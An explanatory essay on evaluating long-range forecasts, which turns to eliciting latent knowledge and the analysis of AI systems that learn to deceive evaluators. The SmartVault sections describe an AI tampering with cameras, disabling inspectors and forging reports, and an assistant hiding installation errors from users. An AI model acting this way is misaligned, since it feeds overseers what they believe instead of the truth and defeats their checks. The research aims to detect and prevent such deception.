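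Even a large sample can fail to test a forecast if the underlying process changes. Suppose a risk has been 1% a year for decades and will rise to 5% once a new technology spreads. A forecaster who expects the rise and one who doesn't can have identical records until it happens.

Sometimes nobody can check a forecast even when its date arrives. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found old long-range forecasts hard to assess because many were vaguely worded. It adds that a variable a government agency measures reliably today may not be measured reliably decades later.

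### Evidence from forecasts over 25 years

If people who forecast well over five years also forecast well over twenty-five, we could use their short-range records to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides the best direct evidence. It scores forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Both groups estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also estimated which borders would change. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

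| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rows show the score for giving every country a probability equal to the frequency observed later, which nobody could have known in advance. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over non-specialists at any time range. On these two topics, then, the group of specialists that had an advantage at five years also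 had one at 25 years, and the group that had none at five years had none at 25.

The nuclear result rests on very few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status. The researchers asked about some countries in both years and at three ranges, so these events produced ten positive outcomes, half of them from Pakistan's tests in 1998. The paper's main significance test treats 42 questions at three ranges as 126 observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

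Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving variables to give forecasters a chance, and they concede that their questions were easy and the period was calm. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports that specialists' 25-year forecasts ranked countries with an AUC of 0.97, against 0.89 for generalists. It attributes such high values to a mix of easy questions and unusually gifted professionals. The forecasters also had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so they could not distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 2%.

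In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the risk of nuclear war over the following 25 years. Nuclear specialists gave an average of 11%, and the others gave 18%. The specialists scored better because no war occurred, but they would have scored worse if one had. Tetlock and colleagues note that we can never know whether the true risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, there would be a 28% chance of no war in 25 years.

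### The existential-risk tournament

A larger study began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the answers.

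Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Individual forecasters in both groups typically did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. These four outcomes all reflect the same surge in AI, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. But they show that people with excellent records can be badly wrong about a field that starts to change faster.

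The institute also compared accuracy on the resolved questions with beliefs about risks up to 2100 and found correlations close to zero. The more accurate forecasters did not hold consistently different views about those risks, so giving them more weight would do little to settle the disagreement in this tournament. This result doesn't show that short-range skill is useless at long range, since nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2100.

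### AI forecasters on live benchmarks

AI systems can answer far more questions than people can, so they can be tested on more cases. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench asks them only about events whose outcomes are not yet known. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best language model in its sample, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

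One weakness of this comparison is that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust for the difficulty of questions they never saw. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are competing with a snapshot. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. Some evidence from the forecasting site Metaculus also suggests that general-purpose models lag behind. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May 2026, models without special forecasting tools were approaching the site's crowd forecast but were still far from its professional forecasters.

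About half of ForecastBench's scoring is based on prediction-market questions, and systems can see the market's current price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten that price after correcting for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A system that copied the price would therefore have done about as well as the best forecasters.

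The main limitation for long-range forecasts is the short time span tested. A new system enters the main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts, so its first ranking reflects events over a few weeks. Matching superforecasters on these questions is an achievement, but whether that skill extends to forecasts decades ahead is an open question for both AI systems and people.

### Testing on past events

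Researchers can pretend that it is an earlier date, ask a system to predict what has happened since, and score its answers immediately. This is called backtesting. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show several ways in which the correct answers can leak to the system.

Choosing only questions that can already be graded can reveal their answers. If a time traveller from 2035 asks whether we will find alien life before 2040 and promises to grade our reply on the spot, the answer must be yes, because in 2035 nobody could yet be sure that it was no. Similarly, a system that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out that Queen Elizabeth did not live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so the question can only have resolved already if she died. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one existing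 dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way.

Search engines also leak later information, because websites update old pages without changing the date and today's ranking methods reflect what later became important. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to pages from before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently, although it became world-famous only with the pandemic. Filtering reduces these leaks but doesn't eliminate them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI has matched superforecasters, discusses a system with a backtested Brier score of 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results.

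A model may also have information about events after its stated training cutoff. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. They acknowledge that this could have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit.

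Even a clean backtest covers a limited period, and one event can dominate it. A system tested on political questions for 2025 could treat its guess about the 2024 American election as certain and base every other answer on it. It would do badly half the time, but when the guess was right it would outscore a more careful system. If researchers compare many systems, the top scorer is likely to be one that gambled this way and got lucky.

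A more basic problem with long-range forecasts is that a fair backtest over thirty years needs a system with no information from the past thirty years, and today's leading models are trained on text written throughout that time.

### Consistency checks

Some errors in forecasts can be found before the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance that a treaty will be in force in 2040 and a 60% chance that it won't, at least one number is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed in 2023 that researchers use such contradictions to evaluate systems whose answers nobody can check. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) developed this idea into a common measure for ten kinds of check. The measure is how much a trader could be certain of winning by betting against the forecasts.

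Let $a$ be the forecast that the event will happen and $b$ the forecast that it won't. Treat both as prices set by a market maker. A trader who moves a price from $p_0$ to $p$ receives $\log p-\log p_0$ if the answer turns out to be yes and $\log(1-p)-\log(1-p_0)$ if it is no. Suppose the trader moves the two prices to $p$ and $1-p$, which add up to 1. The total profit is then

$$\log\frac{p^2}{a(1-b)}\ \text{ if the event happens,}\qquad \log\frac{(1-p)^2}{(1-a)\,b}\ \text{ if it does not.}$$

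The trader's best guaranteed profit comes from choosing $p$ so that the two are equal. That gives

$$V=-2\log\!\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right).$$

When $a$ and $b$ add up to 1, $V$ is zero. For the treaty forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and gains 0.01 whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues use 0.01 as the threshold for failing a check. The measure is stricter for forecasts near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 are also 0.1 away from adding up to 1, but their $V$ is 0.057.

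One study tested several language models from 2024 on questions with known answers to see whether consistent models were also accurate. Overall inconsistency had a correlation with the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, of 0.62 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles, so more consistent models tended to be more accurate. The most informative check compared the probability of two events together with the probability of one multiplied by that of the other given the first. Its correlations were 0.92 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the check on an event and its negation, they were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that contradicted themselves less on this check were, if anything, less accurate.

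Part of the relationship between consistency and accuracy exists because better models are better at both. When Paleka and colleagues made a model more consistent by adjusting its forecasts to remove contradictions, its accuracy did not reliably improve. A forecaster can also pass several of the consistency checks by answering 50% to every question. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will show whether the relationship holds over a few years.

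Checking forecasts for consistency cannot replace checking them against outcomes, as an invented example shows. A coastal city may build a flood barrier by 2040, and a flood may hit the city by 2050.

| Claim | Forecast | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| The city builds the barrier | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Flood, if there is a barrier | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Flood, if there is no barrier | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Barrier and flood | 0.08 | 0.12 |
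| Flood | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| No flood | 0.82 | 0.25 |

All six forecasts are wrong, but they are consistent with one another. For instance, $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.5=0.18$. More checks would not help, because any set of forecasts derived from a single probability distribution passes all of them, whether or not that distribution is correct. A forecaster who gave 0.75 to a flood and 0.35 to no flood would fail the check with a $V$ of 0.012, despite being much closer to the truth.

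### Reciprocal scoring

The judgement of other forecasters can also substitute for the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes the method of that name for questions that nobody can resolve. Organisers divide people with strong forecasting records into two separate teams, and each person tries to predict the other team's median forecast. The prize shrinks with the squared distance between the prediction and that median. Someone who expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth should do the same.

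The method has had one encouraging test. Researchers randomly assigned forecasters to either reciprocal scoring or an ordinary proper scoring rule, on questions with checkable answers. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than a control group with no reward for accuracy. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to rank 13 American policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths. Their estimates converged, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because the method rewards agreement.

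Karger and colleagues explain how rewarding forecasters for matching each other can go wrong. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer 500 million after careful research, 100 million after a quick search, or zero, and in each case nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the research, only the careful answer is stable, provided that everyone who does the research expects the others to reach the same result.

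Private information causes a different problem. A forecaster who has read an obscure article in a foreign language may ignore it because the other team probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. This calculation doesn't apply if nobody on the team reads the language, because the chances are then not independent.

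Large teams do not correct an error that everyone shares. Suppose the organisers of the 2022 tournament had used reciprocal scoring for the Mathematical Olympiad question, and a superforecaster privately believed that the chance of a gold medal by 2025 was 30%. That superforecaster would have scored best by reporting the 2.3% that the other superforecasters gave, and worse by reporting the more accurate 30%.

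### Self-resolving prediction markets

In a normal prediction market, traders are paid according to what happens. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed one that pays them according to its own last forecast. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports and give a probability. After each report the market closes with some fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. The last few people receive a flat fee. Everyone else is paid for bringing the forecast closer to the final report $r$. Someone who changes it from $q_0$ to $q$ receives

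$$r\log\frac{q}{q_0}+(1-r)\log\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}.$$

A forecaster who raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 gains 0.17 if the final report is 0.8 and loses 0.09 if it is 0.5. Repeating the previous forecast scores zero, so forecasters gain nothing by all giving the same lazy answer.

The final report can substitute for the outcome because the last forecaster has seen more than anyone before them. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a forecaster earns the most by reporting honestly if everyone else is honest and enough people report after them. With enough later information, a misleading early report cannot change the final one much.

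The proof assumes that all participants start from the same prior probabilities, reason perfectly and know this about each other. It also assumes that their pieces of information are independent given the true outcome. The independence assumption is hard to satisfy for a forecast about 2056, because most people will have read the same few studies. If one flawed study has misled everyone, later forecasters repeat its error, and the market pays earlier forecasters for anticipating that error.

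*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more critical of ordinary prediction markets that pay out on their own final price. It calls them bubbles because nothing outside the market determines what a share is worth. It also discusses a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices instead of the results. The market's accuracy is not evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected the results to decide their pay.

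### Scoring against later forecasts

A simpler method is to wait a few years and compare today's forecast with a newer one. If forecasters in 2036 know much more about 2056 than we do, their forecasts can stand in for the outcome. Let $p$ be today's forecast and $q$ the later one, and suppose that among all cases with a given $p$ and $q$, the event happens with frequency $q$. By the earlier formula, today's forecast then affects its expected Brier score only through $(p-q)^2$. If this condition holds for two forecasters, the one with the smaller average $(p-q)^2$ also has the better expected Brier score in 2056, so we can rank them twenty years early.

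We can check whether later forecasts meet this condition only for events whose outcomes are already known. If they don't meet it, the method rewards people for predicting future opinion. Suppose an event has a 20% chance, but by 2036 forecasters have wrongly agreed on 5%. Today's forecast of 20% then receives a penalty of 0.0225, while a forecast of 5% receives none.

Scoring a system against a crowd's forecast also rewards copying. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that ForecastBench scored unresolved market questions against the human crowd, so a system with no forecasting skill could match the standard by looking up a recent crowd forecast. The paper recommends measuring how much a system improves on the crowd instead. For a thirty-year forecast, that improvement cannot be seen until the outcome is known or the crowd's forecast changes.

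## How does the limit lead to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge?

A forecasting system scored against a crowd's opinion can do well by copying the crowd. Something similar can happen when people train an AI system to answer questions and mark its answers by their own judgement. If the system has information they lack, the answers they already believe may earn the best marks.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about facts its questioners cannot observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC).

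### The SmartVault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. People can watch the diamond through a camera, but the building's machinery is too complicated for them to operate, so an AI system runs it. The system is built around a predictor, which uses what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video people would judge to be good.

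Some sequences of actions are simple enough for people to follow. With others, people can judge only a video of a diamond on its pedestal. The actions may have stopped a thief, or they may have replaced the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera. More cameras would catch some of this tampering, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

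OI does not help here. The case is the early footage together with the actions, and the recorded outcome is the later footage. Suppose the predictor gives every possible video the same probability that Nature does, so every distinguisher has an advantage of zero. As with any unrecorded fact, we can attach to each case any answer about whether the diamond is still there, and the predictor passes the test perfectly whether those answers are true or false.

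The predictor may still contain the right answer. It learns only from video, but a theft can have visible effects later, for example if a thief puts a screen in front of the camera and the screen rips. A predictor that keeps track of the diamond will predict that footage more accurately than one that doesn't. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, but roughly, they take the predictor to know that the diamond is gone if some feature of its computation reliably tracks the diamond and its predictions are accurate because of that feature. They also restrict the problem to plain questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

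### The direct translator and the human simulator

To get answers, developers can add a reporter, a second output that has access to the predictor's internal computation. They would train it on cases people understand completely, such as when a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They would hope that it also answers correctly in cases people do not understand.

Christiano and colleagues analyse this plan with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which arrows show what depends directly on what, together with the probability of each variable's values given the variables that point to it. Once we fix the values of the observed variables, we can infer probabilities for the others. In their example, the predictor takes the early footage and the actions as given, infers everything else, and outputs the later footage. The people who label the training cases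 have their own Bayes net, which they use to infer from the actions and all the footage whether the diamond is there.

A reporter could use these two nets in two ways. A direct translator converts what the predictor has inferred into the variables that people use. For instance, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people have one variable for where the diamond is. The translator would check which points contain the diamond and report whether they lie inside the vault. A human simulator runs the human inference on the actions and the predicted footage, and reports what a person would conclude. It ignores most of what the predictor has inferred.

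Suppose developers train on 1,000 easy cases that people label correctly. Both reporters answer all 1,000 correctly, so developers have no reason to prefer either based on the training data. The earlier argument about unrecorded facts compared one report in two worlds with the same records, while this one compares two reporters that fit the records of a single world equally well.

Later, a more capable system runs the vault, and in 5% of cases it tampers in a way no human can see. The table shows 1,000 of these later cases, assuming the predictor has correctly inferred what happened in all of them.

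| What happened | Cases | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond still there | 900 | there | there | there |
| Visible theft | 50 | gone | gone | gone |
| Hidden theft | 50 | there | gone | there |

If we score the reporters against the human labels, the simulator gets 100% and the translator 95%. Scoring them against the facts would reverse the result. An OI test that treats the labels as recorded outcomes has the same flaw. The distinguisher that returns 1 when the label is "there" does so on 95% of the real records, 95% of the outcomes simulated from the simulator's answers, and 90% of those simulated from the translator's. The simulator therefore passes, and the translator fails for any margin below 0.05. Further training on these labels would push a truthful reporter towards telling people what they already think.

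Inspecting the vault could correct this. If people opened 100 of the 1,000 vaults at random, they would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one hidden theft, and the translator would then score higher. Christiano and colleagues accept that such checks are useful, but they want a method that still works when checks fail. In their worst case, the AI system disables the inspectors and writes the inspection report itself. An inspection also comes too late if people asked the question to decide whether to carry out a dangerous plan.

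### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a possible situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. A single plausible counterexample defeats the proposal.

The builder could begin by asking one person to operate the vault and try to fool the others. The operator then labels the cases, since she knows what she did. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who considers only three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets a bad mark because it repeats the mistake, while the direct translator gets a good one.

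But a reporter could run the human inference more thoroughly than any person would. If it checked all hundred weaknesses, it would match the operator's labels in every case. It would still miss an attack relying on a property of transistors that no human understands, and the operator cannot label attacks she could not have devised.

AI assistants might help people to understand such attacks. Several existing proposals would train assistants for this kind of work by breaking hard tasks into parts small enough for people to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these proposals succeed completely, but worry about how much computation the assistants would need. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computation than training one that can also explain the folding to a biologist. Similarly, the predictor may acquire knowledge that people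 and their assistants could reach only with much more computation. A reporter that reasons from the best picture of the world people can build with the computation available would pass every test they could set, but would miss any tampering that can be detected only with the predictor's additional knowledge.

A more radical proposal, imitative generalisation, searches for the change to the human Bayes net that would let people make the best predictions, even if they could not have discovered it themselves. The operator would then use the improved net to label cases. But the net that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond" or "thief", or may keep those names and change what they stand for. People could then predict the footage very well without being able to say what had happened to the diamond.

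Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the task of finding the right correspondence between such a model and human concepts. A model's ontology is the set of things it uses to describe the world. A predictor might represent the world as atoms or physical fields where people think of solid objects. It might also predict society from principles that never mention what any individual wants. They worry most about models whose workings do not divide into anything people would recognise as concepts. They suggest that people who could examine such a model might recognise the right correspondence when they saw it. But they have no general procedure for recognising it, and were unsure whether ontology identification made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

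### Penalties on the reporter

If no set of labels can separate the two reporters, training might still favour the translator for another reason, such as a penalty on complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the penalty can fail when the predictor is very large. Suppose specifying how people reason takes a billion numbers. A simulator needs that many for any predictor. A dictionary might take ten million for a small predictor and ten billion for a large one that is remote from human concepts, and the penalty would then favour the simulator.

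Penalising computation time looks more promising. The simulator must work through human inferences for each question, while the translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. But if the training cases are easy for humans to reason about, the simulator's work stays roughly constant as predictors grow, while the translator's may increase. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than the others, and leave open whether a well-chosen set of hard cases would give the translator a lasting advantage.

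Other penalties try to exploit the simulator's particular habits:

- The simulator needs the predicted footage, which the predictor computes last, so developers could penalise reliance on late stages of the computation. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera, and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. What people will believe is then settled before the theft is, and a reporter in a hurry does best to report the belief.
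- A translator fits one predictor, while a simulator works with any predictor that produces video. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) compares this to testing a suspect translator of Chinese with a recording in Japanese. But a simulator could check which predictor it was attached to, and talk nonsense whenever it found the wrong one.
- Developers could compare answers across cases. It would be suspicious if a reporter mentioned tampering in one case and denied it in another that was nearly identical but harder for people to judge. A bad reporter could respond by keeping its answers consistent in every way that people can check, just as a set of wrong forecasts can be perfectly consistent.

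In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. It reported receiving 197 proposals and awarding $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Some proposals relied on extra tasks in which the reporter had to help predict human behaviour. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter is a scrambled human simulator. This reporter would be no more useful in those tasks than a direct translator, because unscrambling it could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch.

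These counterexamples describe what could happen without estimating how likely it is, and several require a predictor unlike any that existed in 2021. Christiano and colleagues defend the high standard by arguing that a method that works for today's systems might suddenly fail for more capable ones. Christiano gave roughly even odds that a solution for the worst case exists. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes how the center shifted in 2025 to the more specific goal of understanding a neural network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs.

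### Honesty in a causal influence diagram

ELK began as an informal problem. Friedl and colleagues state it mathematically with causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. The arrows into a decision node come from everything the agent can observe when making that decision.

One of their examples is an AI system that answers questions about the weather. It receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, so the diagram has arrows from these variables to its decision. Sunshine affects the measurements, but neither the system nor its developers have a direct record of it. Developers cannot base feedback on something they do not observe, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

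Whether a variable is latent depends on the observer. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and the planet was latent for all of them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A variable can be latent for one observer and not another even when both have the same data. For example, a drone may send its operators raw laser scanner measurements that its software can interpret but they cannot.

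The environment has a true causal model $\mathcal M^*$, and the agent has its own model $\mathcal M^A$. If someone asks for the value of a variable $Y$, the answer $y$ is truthful when $Y$ really equals $y$. It is honest when

$$y\in\arg\max_{v}\,\Pr_{\mathcal M^A}(Y=v\mid x).$$

Here $x$ is everything the agent observes when it answers, and $\arg\max$ gives the value of $v$ that is most probable under the agent's model. An honest answer is the agent's best guess. If it gives sunshine a probability of 0.4, rain 0.35 and fog 0.25, the honest answer is "sunshine". The definition suits systems that make plain statements, but those statements don't show how uncertain the system is.

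Friedl and colleagues also explain why proper scoring rules do not solve the problem. A scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to be honest whenever the forecast is rewarded according to the outcome, but ELK requires the system to stay honest after training, when nobody scores its answers.

An honest answer can be false because the speaker lacks information or has a bad model of the situation. For example, a football referee who relies on assistants who are right 99% of the time may lack the information to avoid repeating one of their rare mistakes. A referee with perfect assistants may overrule a correct call out of a mistaken belief that the assistants have taken bribes.

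Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers coincide when neither problem is present. They assume that the agent's observations settle the question, so that the true model gives one answer a probability of 1, and that the agent is capable enough. Richens and Everitt had already proved that if an agent performs within $\delta$ of the best possible level across a wide range of changes to its environment, the probabilities in its model must be close to the true ones. The agent's probability for the true answer is then at least $1-C\delta$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the environment. If $C\delta$ is below one half, the true answer is the agent's best guess.

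This covers the SmartVault if the predictor can work out for certain where the diamond is, but not most forecasts, because today's evidence rarely establishes what will happen. The proof also assumes that an answer affects the agent's reward only directly, which may be false if people act on the answer.

Rewarding true answers encourages honesty more widely than this, since an agent that wants to give as many correct answers as possible should always state its best guess. But developers can reward true answers only if they can recognise them.

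### When evaluators make predictable mistakes

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's verdict and 0 otherwise. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, given what the agent observes, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. For example, suppose that after some sequence of actions there is a 90% chance that the diamond is gone, but a 95% chance that the evaluator will say it is there. The honest answer, "gone", earns 0.05 on average, while "there" earns 0.95. If training includes learnable mistakes, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is therefore dishonest. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, a more general name for the human simulator.

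Random slips do not have this effect. If an evaluator presses the wrong button in 2% of cases, the truth is still the most probable verdict in each case, so honest reports still get the highest expected reward. The theorem also applies only to agents that get the highest possible reward. If people had fallen for two fakes among the 1,000 training cases, the simulator would have scored 1,000 and the translator 998. The reward would then favor the simulator, but the difference might be too small to affect real training.

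The same incentive affects systems that learn to act. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a system's outputs, and training shifts the system's behaviour towards what they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people see only part of what the system did. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention one of the packages, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid the error from a failed installation.

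For illustration, suppose that skipping the package is worth 0 to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6. A user who sees nothing in the log believes with probability $p$ that the assistant hid an error, and so values the log at $-6p$. After a failure, hiding the error looks better than showing it if $-6p>-5$, that is, if $p$ is below about 0.83. The user would therefore teach the assistant to show its errors only if they were suspicious enough for $p$ to be above that level.

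Lang and colleagues prove a general result about such cases. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true value of what a policy $\pi$ does, and $J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi)$ the average value that people give it from what they see. Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which they overrate its results, and $E^-(\pi)$ the average amount by which they underrate them. Then

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+E^+(\pi)-E^-(\pi).$$

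With unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the policy with the highest $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$. Suppose this policy looks better than the truly best one but is worse. Then $E^+-E^-$ must be larger for this policy than for the best one, so either $E^+$ is higher or $E^-$ is lower. Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation, because people overrate the system more than they would have overrated the best policy. They call the second overjustification, because the system sacrifices real value to avoid looking worse than it is. For example, a doctoral student overjustifies by spending a whole hour with a supervisor on last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what people see.

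Feedback might not determine what users want, even if developers try to correct for what people cannot see and know exactly what each user believes. Suppose a successful installation looks the same with or without the command that hides errors, and the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant used the command. Developers can learn only the average $0.9a+0.1b$ from the feedback, where $a$ is the value of success without the command and $b$ is the value with it. An average of 5 fits $a=b=5$, but it also fits $a=0$ and $b=50$, which would make hiding errors very attractive.

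In four small simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version that modelled the user's limited view found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one to luck. In the fourth, this version still learned to hide errors. Lang and colleagues suggest that people could instead ask the system about whatever they cannot see, which would require solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

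### When evaluators make no mistakes during training

Now suppose the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. The developers with 1,000 correct labels are in this position. Friedl and colleagues prove that the developers' training may still produce an evaluation simulator.

The proof compares the goal of giving the answer that is most probably true with the goal of giving the answer that matches the evaluator's verdict. In training, the same behaviour is best for both goals. An agent that has an accurate model of the world but always pursues the second goal therefore performs as well in training as any agent can. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well in training, it may produce this one. Once the evaluator makes a mistake, the agent repeats it, even though its own model contains the right answer.

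The theorem shows that this can happen but gives no probability. The result depends mainly on the assumption of indifference, since a method that may produce any capable agent may produce a dishonest one, or an honest one. Friedl and colleagues define indifference partly by what the developers know, so the result is best understood as a limit on what developers can guarantee. Their paper's summary makes the broader claim that no training method can provide certainty if it relies on feedback and looks only at behaviour. This follows only if developers cannot know which capable agents such methods favour. Real training is not indifferent, because the network's design, its starting point and its earlier training all make some solutions easier to reach than others.

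The theorem also assumes that the developers and the agent use the same variables to describe the world, so it does not address ontology identification. This makes the result more worrying in one respect, because a reporter could learn to imitate the evaluator even if translating the agent's knowledge were trivial. But the theory does not define an honest answer about a diamond when nothing in the agent's model corresponds to one.

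Developers could avoid the theorem's conclusion by training on cases in which the evaluator would normally be wrong but somebody has established the truth. They would need such cases for every kind of situation in which the evaluator might err, because the proof still holds if even one kind is missing. They could also choose between reporters by examining their internal workings as well as their answers.

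### The case for favourable generalisation

Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that training on easy cases would produce a direct translator. The predictor already represents what is going on, and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer questions.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. If a model already has a clear concept of truth, "say what is true" may be a simpler fit to the training labels than "say what this evaluator would believe", even when a few labels are wrong. The paper cites experiments from 2023 in which Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models corrected some of the weaker models' mistakes without seeing the right answers. They did better when they were first given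 extra training on unlabelled data related to the task, which may have made the relevant concepts more prominent.

The strong models also copied some of the mistakes. Harris and colleagues expect this when an evaluator's errors follow a simple pattern, as when people tend to reward answers that match their views. Their method is to describe the evaluator and its weaknesses to the model during training, then describe a better evaluator when the model is in use.

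They tested this on a language model with seven billion parameters, which had to say whether a person's answer to a one-digit addition was right. When the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing. The value of $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the model was given a description it had not seen before, of an evaluator who could not be swayed at all. Models trained with the descriptions then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without them. The method worked in six of nine runs and failed in the other three.

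This is encouraging, but the task was easier than the SmartVault problem. Training rewarded the model for correcting the person whenever $s$ was below 1, and the prompt indicated that $s$ was below 1 here, so the model only had to extend a pattern it had already seen. A reporter would have to report hidden tampering without ever having received a correct label for it.

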